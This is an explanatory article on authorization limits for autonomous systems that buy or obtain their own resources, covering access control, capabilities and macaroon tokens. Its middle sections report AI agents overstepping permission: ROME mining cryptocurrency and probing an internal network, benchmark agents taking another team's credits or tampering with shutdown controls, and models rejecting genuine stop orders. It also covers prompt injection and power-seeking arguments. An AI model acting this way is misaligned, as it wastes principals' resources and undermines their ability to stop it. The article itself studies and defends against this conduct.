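# Authorization boundaries for autonomous systems that acquire their own resources

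## Resources, owners and permission

An autonomous system is a robot or program that chooses its own next steps within a task that people have set. Some of these systems now also obtain the electricity, money and computing capacity they need for the task, along with the keys and passwords that open other systems. An authorization boundary separates what such a system may obtain or use from what it may not. Computer security has dealt with boundaries of this kind since the 1960s, mostly for people and programs that read stored files. A system that acquires its own resources complicates these boundaries because each thing it obtains may expand what it can do next.

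In a hypothetical example, a courier company runs delivery robots in a city. One afternoon, the software of robot 17 spends €2.50 on three purchases. It buys 0.8 kilowatt-hours of electricity for €0.40 at a charging post in a supermarket's car park, and pays a €1.20 toll to cross a privately owned bridge. When a street closure blocks the robot's route, it rents a server from a cloud provider for an hour, at €0.90, to work out a new one. The server comes with an access key, a long string of characters that opens the server. Because of how someone set up the company's cloud account, the key also opens the storage where the company keeps its customers' addresses.

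The courier company is the *principal*, the person or organization on whose behalf a system acts and who gives it permission. A *resource owner* is whoever controls the electricity, money, computing capacity or account that the system wants to use. The supermarket controls the electricity, and the cloud provider controls the server. The toll money belongs to the courier company, so for that money the company is both principal and resource owner. A *grant* is a recorded permission from a principal or resource owner to a system. Its *scope* is the set of limits on amount, rate, purpose, counterparty (the other side of the deal), time, place and the right to pass the grant on. A *credential* is a secret or signed object, such as a key, token or certificate, that a provider accepts as proof of permission.

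"Principal" has another meaning in computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, uses the word for the entity that receives authorizations, which here would be the robot's software, not the company behind it.

A credential can work without a grant, or after the grant has ended. A thief who copies the access key can use it without ever having been given permission. If the courier company withdraws the robot's permission but nobody tells the cloud provider, the robot's key still works. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this to diamonds in a vault, where anyone with a copy of the combination can take any of them. They mention a partial remedy, already in use in the 1970s, of giving a password an expiry date or a fixed number of uses, so that a stolen one soon stops working. A stricter device is the capability, an unforgeable reference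 that both names a resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways.

### Who is asking, what they may do, what they did

Network engineers had to separate these matters by 2000, when travellers were connecting to the internet through companies with which they had no contract. *Criteria for Evaluating AAA Protocols for Network Access* (Aboba, Calhoun and colleagues, 2000) defines three acts. Authentication verifies a claimed identity. Authorization determines whether a right, such as access to a resource, "can be granted to the presenter of a particular credential". Accounting collects information on resource use for purposes such as billing and auditing. At the charging post, the operator verifies that the machine at the socket is the courier company's robot 17 (authentication), then determines whether it may draw power (authorization), and afterwards reads 0.8 kilowatt-hours off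 the meter (accounting).

Any one of these can succeed while another fails. A correctly identified robot may have no permission to charge, and a permitted charge may be billed to the wrong customer. Authorization applies to the credential's "presenter", meaning whoever holds it, so a stolen key works unless authentication separately catches the thief. Accounting may come too late, since a monthly bill can't limit what a robot spends on the first afternoon. Aboba and colleagues distinguish real-time accounting, which processes usage within a defined time window, typically to limit financial risk.

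The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet settled how well this scheme carries over to AI agents. Its draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists questions separately under identification, authentication, authorization and auditing. The questions include whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only as long as one task, how an agent proves its authority to perform a specific action, and how an auditor can trace that action back to a human's approval. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments received and invites more on a rolling basis.

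### Two permissions

Acquiring a resource usually requires both the principal's permission to obtain it and the owner's consent to release it. *AAA Authorization Framework* (Vollbrecht, Calhoun et al., 2000) describes how this works for internet services. A user's "home organization" checks whether the user may obtain the service, and may have information the provider lacks, such as a credit limit. The provider then decides based on its agreement with the home organization, without knowing anything specific about the user. Similarly, the supermarket doesn't need to know about robot 17 if it has an arrangement with the courier company.

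In their example, the user may have access between nine and eleven every morning, and the provider has agreed to grant every request from the home organization except between five and ten on Sundays. The request "depends on both agreements being honored", so the user gets access from nine to eleven on Monday through Saturday and from ten to eleven on Sunday. More generally, if *G* is the set of actions that the principal's grant covers and *C* is the set to which the owner consents, the system may take only the actions in *G* ∩ *C*.

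Amazon's cloud division, AWS, enforces this rule automatically when someone in one customer's account requests something in another's. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* gives the example of a developer, Carlos, who tries to save a file in a storage area named "Production-logs" that belongs to another account. The request fails because his own account's rules bar him from any storage area with "log" in its name, and the owner hasn't given him permission either. He then tries the area named "Production" and succeeds because both accounts allow it. His own account gives him full access to the files there, but he cannot delete any because the owner's policy lets him only create and edit them.

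Cases where the owner consents but the principal has not granted permission are easy to overlook, because nobody refuses anything. Suppose the supermarket sells power to any machine that pays, but the courier company has told its robots to charge only at the depot. If robot 17 buys power from the supermarket, the supermarket has done nothing wrong, but the robot has exceeded its permission. The same can happen when the resource is free. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe an agent that signs up under four names to get four free workers (further agents) from a provider willing to supply them, although the task allowed for only one.

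In *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, considered the opposite case, a grant without the owner's consent. The company Power Ventures ran a promotion through the accounts of Facebook users who had clicked a button to agree. In December 2008, Facebook sent it a letter withdrawing any permission, then blocked its network addresses. Power Ventures bypassed the blocks and continued, and the court held it liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against computer trespass. The judges compared the situation to borrowing a friend's jewelry from a safe-deposit box, which requires permission from both the friend, who controls the box, and the bank, which controls the building. If the bank has ejected the borrower for carrying a shotgun, he can't return just because the friend gave him a key.

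Because the users had agreed, the Ninth Circuit accepted that Power Ventures had at least arguable permission until the letter arrived, and it limited damages to the time after that. An owner's silence may therefore be enough to let an operator start, at least under this statute, but a clear refusal ends any such permission.

Ten years later the same appeals court took a different view of a shopping agent. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser whose assistant logs in to a customer's Amazon account and buys things at the customer's direction. Amazon sued, and a district judge granted it an injunction in March 2026. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* quotes the order, which found the second permission missing because the access was "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On August 4 the appeals court vacated the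 injunction. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports the court's holding that the user, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's computers, because the agent is "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". The court did not hold that Amazon's consent was irrelevant.

The ruling depended largely on how the assistant connects to Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the assistant sends screenshots from the user's own machine to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, whereas Power Ventures' servers had caused messages to be sent on Facebook itself. The court left room for claims in contract and tort, and for a different result where an agent has more autonomy or a more direct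 connection. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court let the ruling stand in September. Given these limits, the decision only weakly supports the idea that a principal's permission is enough. Robot 17 has no customer's computer between itself and the cloud provider, so its position looks closer to that of Power Ventures.

### Why one kind of limit does not fit all four

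Once both permissions are in place, someone has to write down how far they go, and here the four resources behave differently.

| | Electricity | Money | Computing capacity | Access key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does use exhaust it? | Yes | Yes, for the payer | The rented hours, yes; the machine remains | No |
| Can someone copy it? | No | No | No, though one order can start many servers | Yes, exactly and unseen |
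| Can the system give it back? | Rarely | By refund, if the payee agrees | Yes, by shutting the server down | Only in name, since copies work until the provider cancels the key |
| Does it create further means of action? | More time and distance | It buys any of the others | It can run new agents | Whatever the key opens |
| Limits that fit | Energy and power | Sum per payment and per day; payee | Number of servers at once; shut-off time | What it opens; expiry; number of uses |

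Electricity is the simplest resource to authorize because a meter captures nearly everything that matters. A robot that takes twice its allowance can travel further, but it cannot do anything of a new kind. Metering is almost useless for a key, because the harm depends on which door it opens and who else has a copy, however often the robot uses it. A server falls in between. It is billed by the hour, but during that hour it may start other agents, each of which may acquire more resources.

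A spending limit, the obvious common measure, misses most of this. If the courier company had capped robot 17 at €10 a day, everything that happened that afternoon, including what happened with customers' addresses, would have stayed within the limit with €7.50 to spare. Zhu and Wang construct a sharper example, in which a task may spend twenty dollars on one isolated server that can only read data. The payment, order and delivery receipt are all correct, but the server arrives with an administrator's credential. In another of their cases, the buyer gets a refund and the money returns to the budget, but the credential that came with the purchase still works. These are thought experiments, not incidents, but they are enough to show that two purchases can leave identical payment records and grant very different powers, so checking payment records alone cannot distinguish them.

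How much a system may acquire is a separate question from what it may do with what it has acquired. The second question also arises with information. A client who shows a tax adviser an income statement wants to stop the adviser from passing it to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Saltzer and Schroeder found that computer systems able to enforce such restrictions on released information were rare and incomplete. Cloud providers now make a similar distinction for servers. Zhu and Wang note that AWS separates permission to launch a server from permission to attach a particular role (a set of rights) to it. Their own proposal goes further by making activation, the decision to let an agent use a resource it has already obtained, a separate step.

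### Least privilege and the written grant

The usual rule for how much a grant should permit is the principle of least privilege. In Saltzer and Schroeder's wording, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They recommend this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces unintended interactions among powerful programs and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine if somebody misuses a privilege. Robot 17's access key violates the principle because the robot needs a server to plan a route, but the key also gives it access to every customer's stored address, which the job doesn't require.

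A companion principle in the same paper is that the author of a grant should refuse everything the grant leaves out. A mistake in a list of permitted actions usually blocks something the system needs, so people notice it quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, perhaps for years.

Least privilege is difficult to apply here because it assumes that someone knows what the job requires. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish it when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment, and whether permissions should change when the agent gains new tools and resources. No one at the courier company knew in the morning that a street would close. If the company had permitted the use of only one charging post and no server, the robot would have been stranded with its parcels. Permission to use "whatever the delivery needs" would have set no limit.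 The remaining option is to specify a range for each field of the scope and accept that the range will sometimes be wrong.

A grant can take many forms, such as a contract, a configuration file, or a mandate, which is a signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. Zhu and Wang's formal grant records, among other things, the issuer, the task, the permitted sources of payment or other inputs, the providers, the purposes and the period of validity. For robot 17, with the courier company as issuer and the day's deliveries as the task, the scope might look like this.

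| Scope field | Charging | Toll | Server | Access key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1 kWh per stop, €3 a day | €2 per crossing | One server, €2 a day | One key |
| Rate | 500 watts | Four crossings a day | One rental at a time | 100 requests a minute |
| Purpose | Finishing the day's deliveries | Reaching an address on the list | Route planning | Opening the rented server only |
| Counterparty | Depot and two named charging firms | The bridge operator | One named cloud provider | The same provider |
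| Time | 08:00 to 20:00 | 08:00 to 20:00 | Shut down after two hours | Expires with the server |
| Place | The delivery district | One bridge | Data centers in the EU | Use from robot 17 only |
| Passing on | No | No | No new agents on the server | No copies |

Some rows are easier to enforce than others. A charging post can cut the current at one kilowatt-hour, and a cloud provider can make a key expire, but neither can detect whether the robot is finishing its deliveries. The last row also covers more than it seems to. Saltzer and Schroeder imagine a user and ask, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" They point out that the answer depends on whether O'Hara has access now, can change who has access, or can change who may make that change. For a robot that buys its own resources, it also depends on whether the robot could buy anything that would give it access to the file.

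## Ways a system can exceed its permission

A violation is any act of obtaining or using a resource that falls outside the principal's grant, outside the resource owner's consent, or both. In the notation of the previous section, it is an action outside *G* ∩ *C*. The definition does not depend on intent or harm, so a robot that takes ten cents' worth of electricity by mistake has committed a trivial violation.

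The table gives an example of each of the six main kinds, using robot 17 and the grant set out earlier.

| Violation | What robot 17 does | Limit it crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Taking without the owner's consent | Plugs into an outdoor socket behind a bakery | The owner's consent |
| Exceeding an amount | Draws 1.4 kilowatt-hours at a stop where it may take 1 | Amount |
| Using an allocated resource for another purpose | Runs a stranger's computing job on the server rented for route planning | Purpose |
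| Using a credential meant for someone else | Opens a map service with robot 12's key, which it found in a shared folder | Who holds the grant |
| Passing permission on | Gives a copy of its server key to another company's agent | Right to pass it on |
| Keeping a resource after the task ends | Leaves the server running after the last delivery | Time |

Of these, only the excess electricity is purely a question of how much the robot takes. The idle server also exceeds a limit on amount if it runs long enough, since at €0.90 an hour it passes the €2 daily limit during the third hour. The stranger's computing job never exceeds such a limit, because the courier company pays for exactly the hours it agreed to, and the bill looks normal.

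Researchers have built tests for several of these violations. In *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), AI agents do simulated office work and can take forbidden shortcuts. In one task, the agent can cover a shortfall in a cloud budget by moving credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it can meet a deadline by submitting a job under a more privileged account than the one assigned to it. In a third, it must finish its analyses before a scheduled shutdown of its machine, but it can prevent the shutdown by tampering with the controls.

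*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), which tests AI models as system administrators, measures excess against the task rather than the grant, looking for behavior that goes "beyond what is necessary for the assigned tasks". The two measures can give different results. If robot 17 needs 0.3 kilowatt-hours to finish its round and takes 0.9, it has taken more than it needs but stayed within its grant. If its battery runs low beside a charging post that the grant doesn't list, it needs power that it has no permission to take.

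### Error, manipulation and the system's own behavior

Suppose robot 17's server is still running at midnight. The shutdown routine may have a bug. A web page the robot read while checking for road closures may have contained an instruction to keep the server on. Or the robot's software may have concluded, unprompted, that a running server would save time in the morning. The cloud bill is the same in each case, but a bug needs to be fixed, a planted instruction calls for a search for the attacker, and a plan the software made on its own calls for a close review of its training.

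Errors include faulty loops that repeat a purchase until the budget is gone and misreadings of what someone has permitted. In *SysAdmin*, each model received ten tasks one after another but could see the names of all ten from the start. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated this list as permission to carry on. After finishing one task, it began the next before anyone had assigned it, guessing the instructions from the task's name. An automated judge flagged some of the model's behavior as power-seeking, but Azarm and colleagues attributed part of it to hallucination or a lack of ability.

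The best-known form of outside manipulation is prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an AI agent called ROME, describes attacks through the prompt itself, the files of a software project and the description of a tool.

Agents can also be too suspicious of orders to stop. Azarm and colleagues interrupted their models with a security alert that ordered them to abandon the task and carried an authentication code from their initial instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts as attempts to trick it. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and in one of them asked for a signed message, which the test had no way to provide. The models had some reason to be suspicious, since Claude's alerts arrived as ordinary user messages and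 anyone who had seen the initial instructions could have copied the code. But an agent that mistakes a genuine stop order for a forgery will keep using resources after its principal has withdrawn permission, so the principal needs a way to withdraw permission that the agent can verify.

When a system exceeds its permission, it is hardest to establish that the system itself produced the behavior, because someone first has to rule out bugs and attackers. ROME's developers had to do this when their training servers started setting off alarms.

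### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

ROME is an open-source agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It writes software and does other work by running commands on a computer. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and a training program adjusts it to favor the attempts that score well. ROME made these attempts in sandboxes, which are closed environments with restricted network access.

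Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security-policy violations coming from the training servers. The violations included attempts to probe or reach resources on the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team at first assumed it was an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured rule for outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs.

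The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system and training-episode records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and according to the model's logs, the agent had initiated the steps that led to it. The agent had mined cryptocurrency on GPUs (the processors used to train AI models) that the team had provisioned for other work. It had also opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed for the tasks.

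The mining used an allocated resource for another purpose. The team had already provisioned the GPUs, so a limit on how many the agent could have would not have stopped the mining. It took computing capacity away from training and raised the team's costs. Probing the internal network was closer to an attempt to take something without consent.

The team describes the incident in two paragraphs and omits most of what an outsider would want to check. It doesn't give dates, the number of episodes, the number of GPUs or hours, or the amount mined or lost. It also doesn't identify the tasks, say whose account would have received the coins, or quote the agent's commands. The team mentions a statistical analysis of its logs but presents only the categories it drew from them. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment from the news site Axios, which covered the case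 in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

The matching times are good evidence that the traffic came from the agent's activity and not from an unrelated intruder, but weaker evidence about what caused it. ROME's developers drew programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and their report lists malicious files in repositories as a means of injection. A hidden mining program in one of those repositories could have set off the same alerts during the same episodes. The team chose popular, actively maintained repositories, which makes this less likely, and it describes the agent as acting "proactively". But it does not say whether it looked for planted code, and nobody else can check without the logs.

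Afterwards the team wrote training tasks containing traps, such as a code-editing job that steers the agent toward altering protected system files. The team paired these tasks with example solutions that avoid the traps. Axios reports that the team also tightened the restrictions on the agent.

### The argument that capable systems seek resources

ROME's developers call the mining and the outside connection "instrumental side effects" of training. The word "instrumental" recalls an older argument, that a capable system will seek resources whatever its goal because resources are useful for nearly everything. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which he presented at a conference in March 2008. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. Drawing also on the transcript of that presentation, *AGI-08 Talk*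 (Omohundro, 2009), and on a later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the steps are these:

1. The system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it.
2. Most goals require physical and computational resources, and more of them usually allow a better result.
3. Obtaining resources is therefore a useful step toward almost any goal. The chess robot could use more computing power for its algorithms, and money for books and tutors.
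4. If the goal gives no weight to other people's interests, the system has no reason of its own to avoid harming them when it obtains resources.

Omohundro concludes that the chess robot will have a motive to break into computers and rob banks, but he adds that systems act on such tendencies "unless something explicitly contradicts them". A grant is supposed to be such a contradiction. Violations therefore follow only if the system gives the limits of its grant too little weight, which is the fourth step of the argument. Without that step, it follows only that a system will want more resources, which it could get by trade or by asking its principal for a larger grant.

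Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of the argument into mathematics. They model the agent's world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function *R* assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward over time, where a factor *γ* between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. The power of a state *s* is, roughly, how well the agent can do from there on average across many possible reward functions:

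POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A permanently shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

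The general proof swaps rewards between matching states in the two sets of options. This turns any reward function under which the agent does better with the smaller set into one under which it does better with the larger set. At least half of the rearrangements that favor one set must therefore favor the larger one, and in this sense optimal policies tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. The theorems do not deal with money, electricity or computing capacity as such. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the tendency to keep options open extends to accumulating resources. They also point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so real systems' reward functions are not drawn at random.

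Critics have mostly argued that an agent will not necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Gallow adds in *Instrumental Divergence* that pursuing something useful takes time and effort. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not going to spend his life trying to become one. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would deliver it later if it stopped to hoard resources. For an ideally rational agent with randomly chosen desires, Gallow finds a bias toward choices that leave more choices open later, much as Turner and colleagues do, but none toward acquiring resources.

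Thorstad also objects to the theorem itself. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does something like counting sheep. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the world, so by the theorem's reasoning most optimal agents would enter it. If they would, the danger is easy to fix. If they would instead stay out because Dreamland's states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

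Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the argument. He shows that power is, in a precise sense, useful for most possible goals, but that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, so it predicts little about a delivery robot at a charging post.

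The critics' strongest points matter less for authorization than they might seem to, because a violation requires only a small fault in a system's goals. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, but he accepts that smaller faults may arise and go undetected. An agent can generally respect fairness and the law and still take another team's cloud credits without permission when a deadline is close.

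ROME is weak evidence for the argument. Mining could support the argument without being required by the tasks, as long as the coins helped with them. Omohundro's robot likewise does not need to rob a bank to play chess, and would do so only because the money helps. But nothing in the team's account suggests that ROME had any use for the coins, and the mining used up computing capacity meant for training. The agent may have had no further aim and only reproduced a familiar pattern from its training data, mining on other people's servers. A better test would give agents the same opportunity twice, once when taking it helps with the task and once when it does not. *Instrumental Choices* includes such a comparison.

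### Ability and inclination

A system may be able to obtain resources without permission and still rarely do so. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, measures the ability of AI agents to replicate autonomously. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite it, together with a study of scheming, as evidence that leading models can acquire resources, deploy computing capacity and keep themselves running when prompted or equipped to do so. They point out that these results do not show whether a model would choose a forbidden route when it has an ordinary alternative.

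In one part of *SysAdmin*, Azarm and colleagues explicitly instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire additional privileges, expand beyond its assigned tasks and persist despite termination signals. An AI judge flagged all 40 of these runs, and human reviewers agreed. Without such instructions, the same model showed power-seeking in an estimated 5.6% of tasks, the highest rate of the seven models tested.

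The main experiment covered 2,800 tasks, some of them under a threat to terminate the model if it passed too few tests. The judge flagged 51 tasks and the reviewers confirmed 40. They checked only a sample of the other 2,749, so they may have missed some cases. Acquiring resources was less common than making unauthorized changes to the system. The threat of termination did not raise the overall rate of power-seeking, but task difficulty may have. Before correction, the rate was 8.7% when models needed 16 to 20 turns for a task and 1.0% when they finished within five. Some of that increase may be due to hallucination, which the experiment did not separate from power-seeking.

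*Instrumental Choices* comes closer to violations as defined here, because its tasks come with written rules. Ten models each did seven tasks in eight versions, three times over, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program then checked the state of the system to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut. After two manual corrections, the count was 86 runs, or 5.1%. Not all of these were violations, since two of the eight versions permitted the shortcut. The published differences between versions allow a breakdown:

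| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Clear prohibition, official route open (four versions) | 17 of 840 (2.0%) |
| Vague rule, official route open | 14 of 210 (6.7%) |
| Clear prohibition, official route blocked | 37 of 210 (17.6%) |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 of 210 (8.1%) |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 of 210 (0.5%) |

The last two rows give a comparison that the ROME case lacks, showing that agents took a permitted shortcut far more often when it helped with the task. This supports a modest version of Omohundro's argument, that agents seek resources partly because they are useful, but it does not show that agents would do so for almost any goal. Telling the agents that success was critical did not change how often they took the shortcut.

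The agents had usually seen the rules. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of all 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the agent had taken a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that stated the limit. In one run of the budget task with the official route blocked, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short. It took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

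Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. A principal who replaces one model with another may therefore change the risk considerably, even if the grant stays the same. The rates may not apply to real deployments. Both 2026 tests used short tasks in simulated workplaces, so they provide little evidence of how an agent would fare against a real bank's identity checks or what it would do over several weeks.

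Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also tested simple remedies on the two Gemini models, using the three tasks with the most cases. With the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. Most of the remaining cases came from the budget task, where the tool for transferring another team's credits still worked.

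## Credentials and capability-based security

Reminding an agent of the rules leaves its tools and credentials as powerful as they were. Capability-based security changes the credentials instead, so that a program can request only what someone has given it the means to request. Suppose the courier company writes down which of its programs may use which resources:

| | Charging post | Map service | Route server | Address storage |
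|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 12 | Draw power | Read | | |
| Robot 17 | Draw power | | Run programs | |
| Billing program | | | | Read and write |

The company can store this table by column or by row. A column becomes an access list, which stays with the resource. The charging post has a list containing robots 12 and 17 and checks each caller's identity against it. A row becomes a set of capabilities, which the user holds. Robot 17 has one for the charging post and one for the route server, and each resource checks only that the capability is genuine. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in 1966, in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. They gave each running computation a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it.

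Access lists and capabilities, the columns and rows of an access matrix, contain the same information but work differently when a program makes a request. Under an access list, the program supplies a name, such as "address storage", and the system uses the program's identity to decide whether to allow the request. A capability is both the name and the permission, so using one also shows which permission the program is relying on. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Mark Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro, 2003) rejects the common belief that the two methods are interchangeable, which it calls the "equivalence myth".

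### The confused deputy

Access lists usually give programs ambient authority, which is permission that applies to whatever a program does because of who it runs as, without being chosen for each request. In 1988 Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, described how ambient authority cost a company its billing records. He calls it "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed:

1. Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.
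2. Tymshare's engineers had the compiler collect usage statistics in another file, in SYSX. So that it could write there, they gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.
3. SYSX also contained the billing file, BILL.
4. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened the file, and the compiler wrote over the billing records.

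The compiler had permission from two sources, the user who ran it and the engineers who installed it. Its request contained only a file name, so the compiler could not specify that it was using the user's permission, which would not have covered BILL.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output in SYSX, but some users have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX contains other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two permissions to use, but some programs needed more than two, and some kinds of permission had nothing to do with files. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

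In his capability version, the compiler starts with a capability to the statistics file and nothing else in SYSX. The user passes it a second capability for the debugging output. A user who may not write to BILL has no capability to BILL to pass, so the attack fails without a specific check to prevent it.

Robot 17's software could fail the way the compiler did. Suppose customers can name a folder to receive a photo of their delivered parcel, and the software runs with a key to all the company's storage. A customer who enters the name of the address file may cause the software to overwrite the addresses with the photo. If customers had to supply an upload link that opens only their own folder, the software would not need the broad key.

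Capabilities protect Hardy's compiler partly because its code fixes which capability to use for each output. An AI agent makes that choice while running, based on text it has read. If it holds capabilities to both the customer's folder and the address file, a planted instruction may still cause it to use the wrong one. The damage is limited to what the agent's capabilities allow, which is a good reason to give it very little access.

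### Processor time and storage in KeyKOS

Hardy went on to work on KeyKOS, an operating system in which programs do everything through capabilities, called keys. Development began at Tymshare in 1975, and the system went into production in January 1983. Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues write in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* that Tymshare wanted exact accounting, uninterrupted service and protection for customers who did not trust one another. KeyKOS therefore had to control how much of the machine each customer used as well as which files they could open.

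It controls processor time through meters. A meter holds an amount of time, and a program can run only if it has a key to one. The system starts with a prime meter, which covers all time from the present "until the end of time", and programs can divide a meter into submeters. When a meter reaches zero, the program stops, but it keeps its data and can continue if someone adds time. The time a program uses also counts against the meters above its own. If a program with a ten-second meter starts a helper on a four-second submeter, the helper stops after four seconds, and the two together cannot use more than ten.

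Storage worked in a similar way. KeyKOS divided its disks into four-kilobyte pages, each with its own key, and kept the keys in space banks. A department that had paid for one megabyte received a key to a space bank holding 256 page keys. The department could then divide its space among subbanks.

In KeyKOS, a program needed a meter key for time to run and a separate key for each file it opened. The system could therefore limit a program's running time separately from what the program could do with that time. Robot 17's cloud purchase combined time and access, since one payment of €0.90 brought both an hour of server time and a key to the customers' addresses.

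Programs could copy a meter key, but this did not create more time because every copy referred to the same meter. Modern credentials often lack this property. If a token's only limit is text such as "up to €2", two programs with copies can each spend €2 unless the provider keeps one running total. The same problem arises when several agents share a budget.

### Narrowing a token twice

Two KeyKOS keys could refer to the same object but carry different rights. *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) gives the example of a weaker key that lets its holder read an object's state but not change it. Making a narrower permission like this before passing it on is called attenuation. In KeyKOS, nobody could forge a stronger key from a weaker one, because only the kernel, the core of the operating system, had access to the bits that made up a key.

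Programs on the internet share no kernel, so they need cryptography to do a kernel's job. In 2014, *Macaroons*, by Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, introduced a credential that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. The credential relies on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short code. Nobody can feasibly produce the right code without the key or work out the key from the code.

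Suppose the courier company wants to give robot 17 a token for the cloud provider, and the robot needs to pass a weaker one to its route-planning program.

1. The cloud provider picks a random identifier *n* and computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*), where *K* is a root key that only the provider knows. The token (*n*, *s*₀) opens everything in the courier company's account, including its servers and storage.
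2. The company narrows the token to one service by adding the condition *c*₁, "service = servers". It computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁), gives the robot (*n*, *c*₁, *s*₁) and keeps *s*₀ to itself.
3. At 14:00 the robot narrows the token to one hour by adding the condition *c*₂, "from 14:00 to 15:00". It computes *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂) and gives the planning program (*n*, *c*₁, *c*₂, *s*₂).

When the planning program makes a request, the provider starts from *K*, computes the three codes in order and compares the last one with *s*₂. It then checks the two conditions. A request made at 14:20 to use a server succeeds. The same request made at 15:05 fails the second condition, and a request for the address storage fails the first at any hour.

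The planning program cannot remove the time limit or change it to 18:00, because either change would require *s*₁, which the robot did not pass on. It has *s*₂, so it can add conditions. But the provider requires all conditions to hold, so adding "until 18:00" would not extend the time limit.

Macaroons can also require proof from a third party. The courier company could add a condition that each request include a fresh proof from the company's approval service, which might issue proofs that last one minute and work only from robot 17's network address. Birgisson and colleagues designed these proofs so that the client ties each one to a particular token before sending it, which prevents a dishonest service that receives a proof from reusing it elsewhere.

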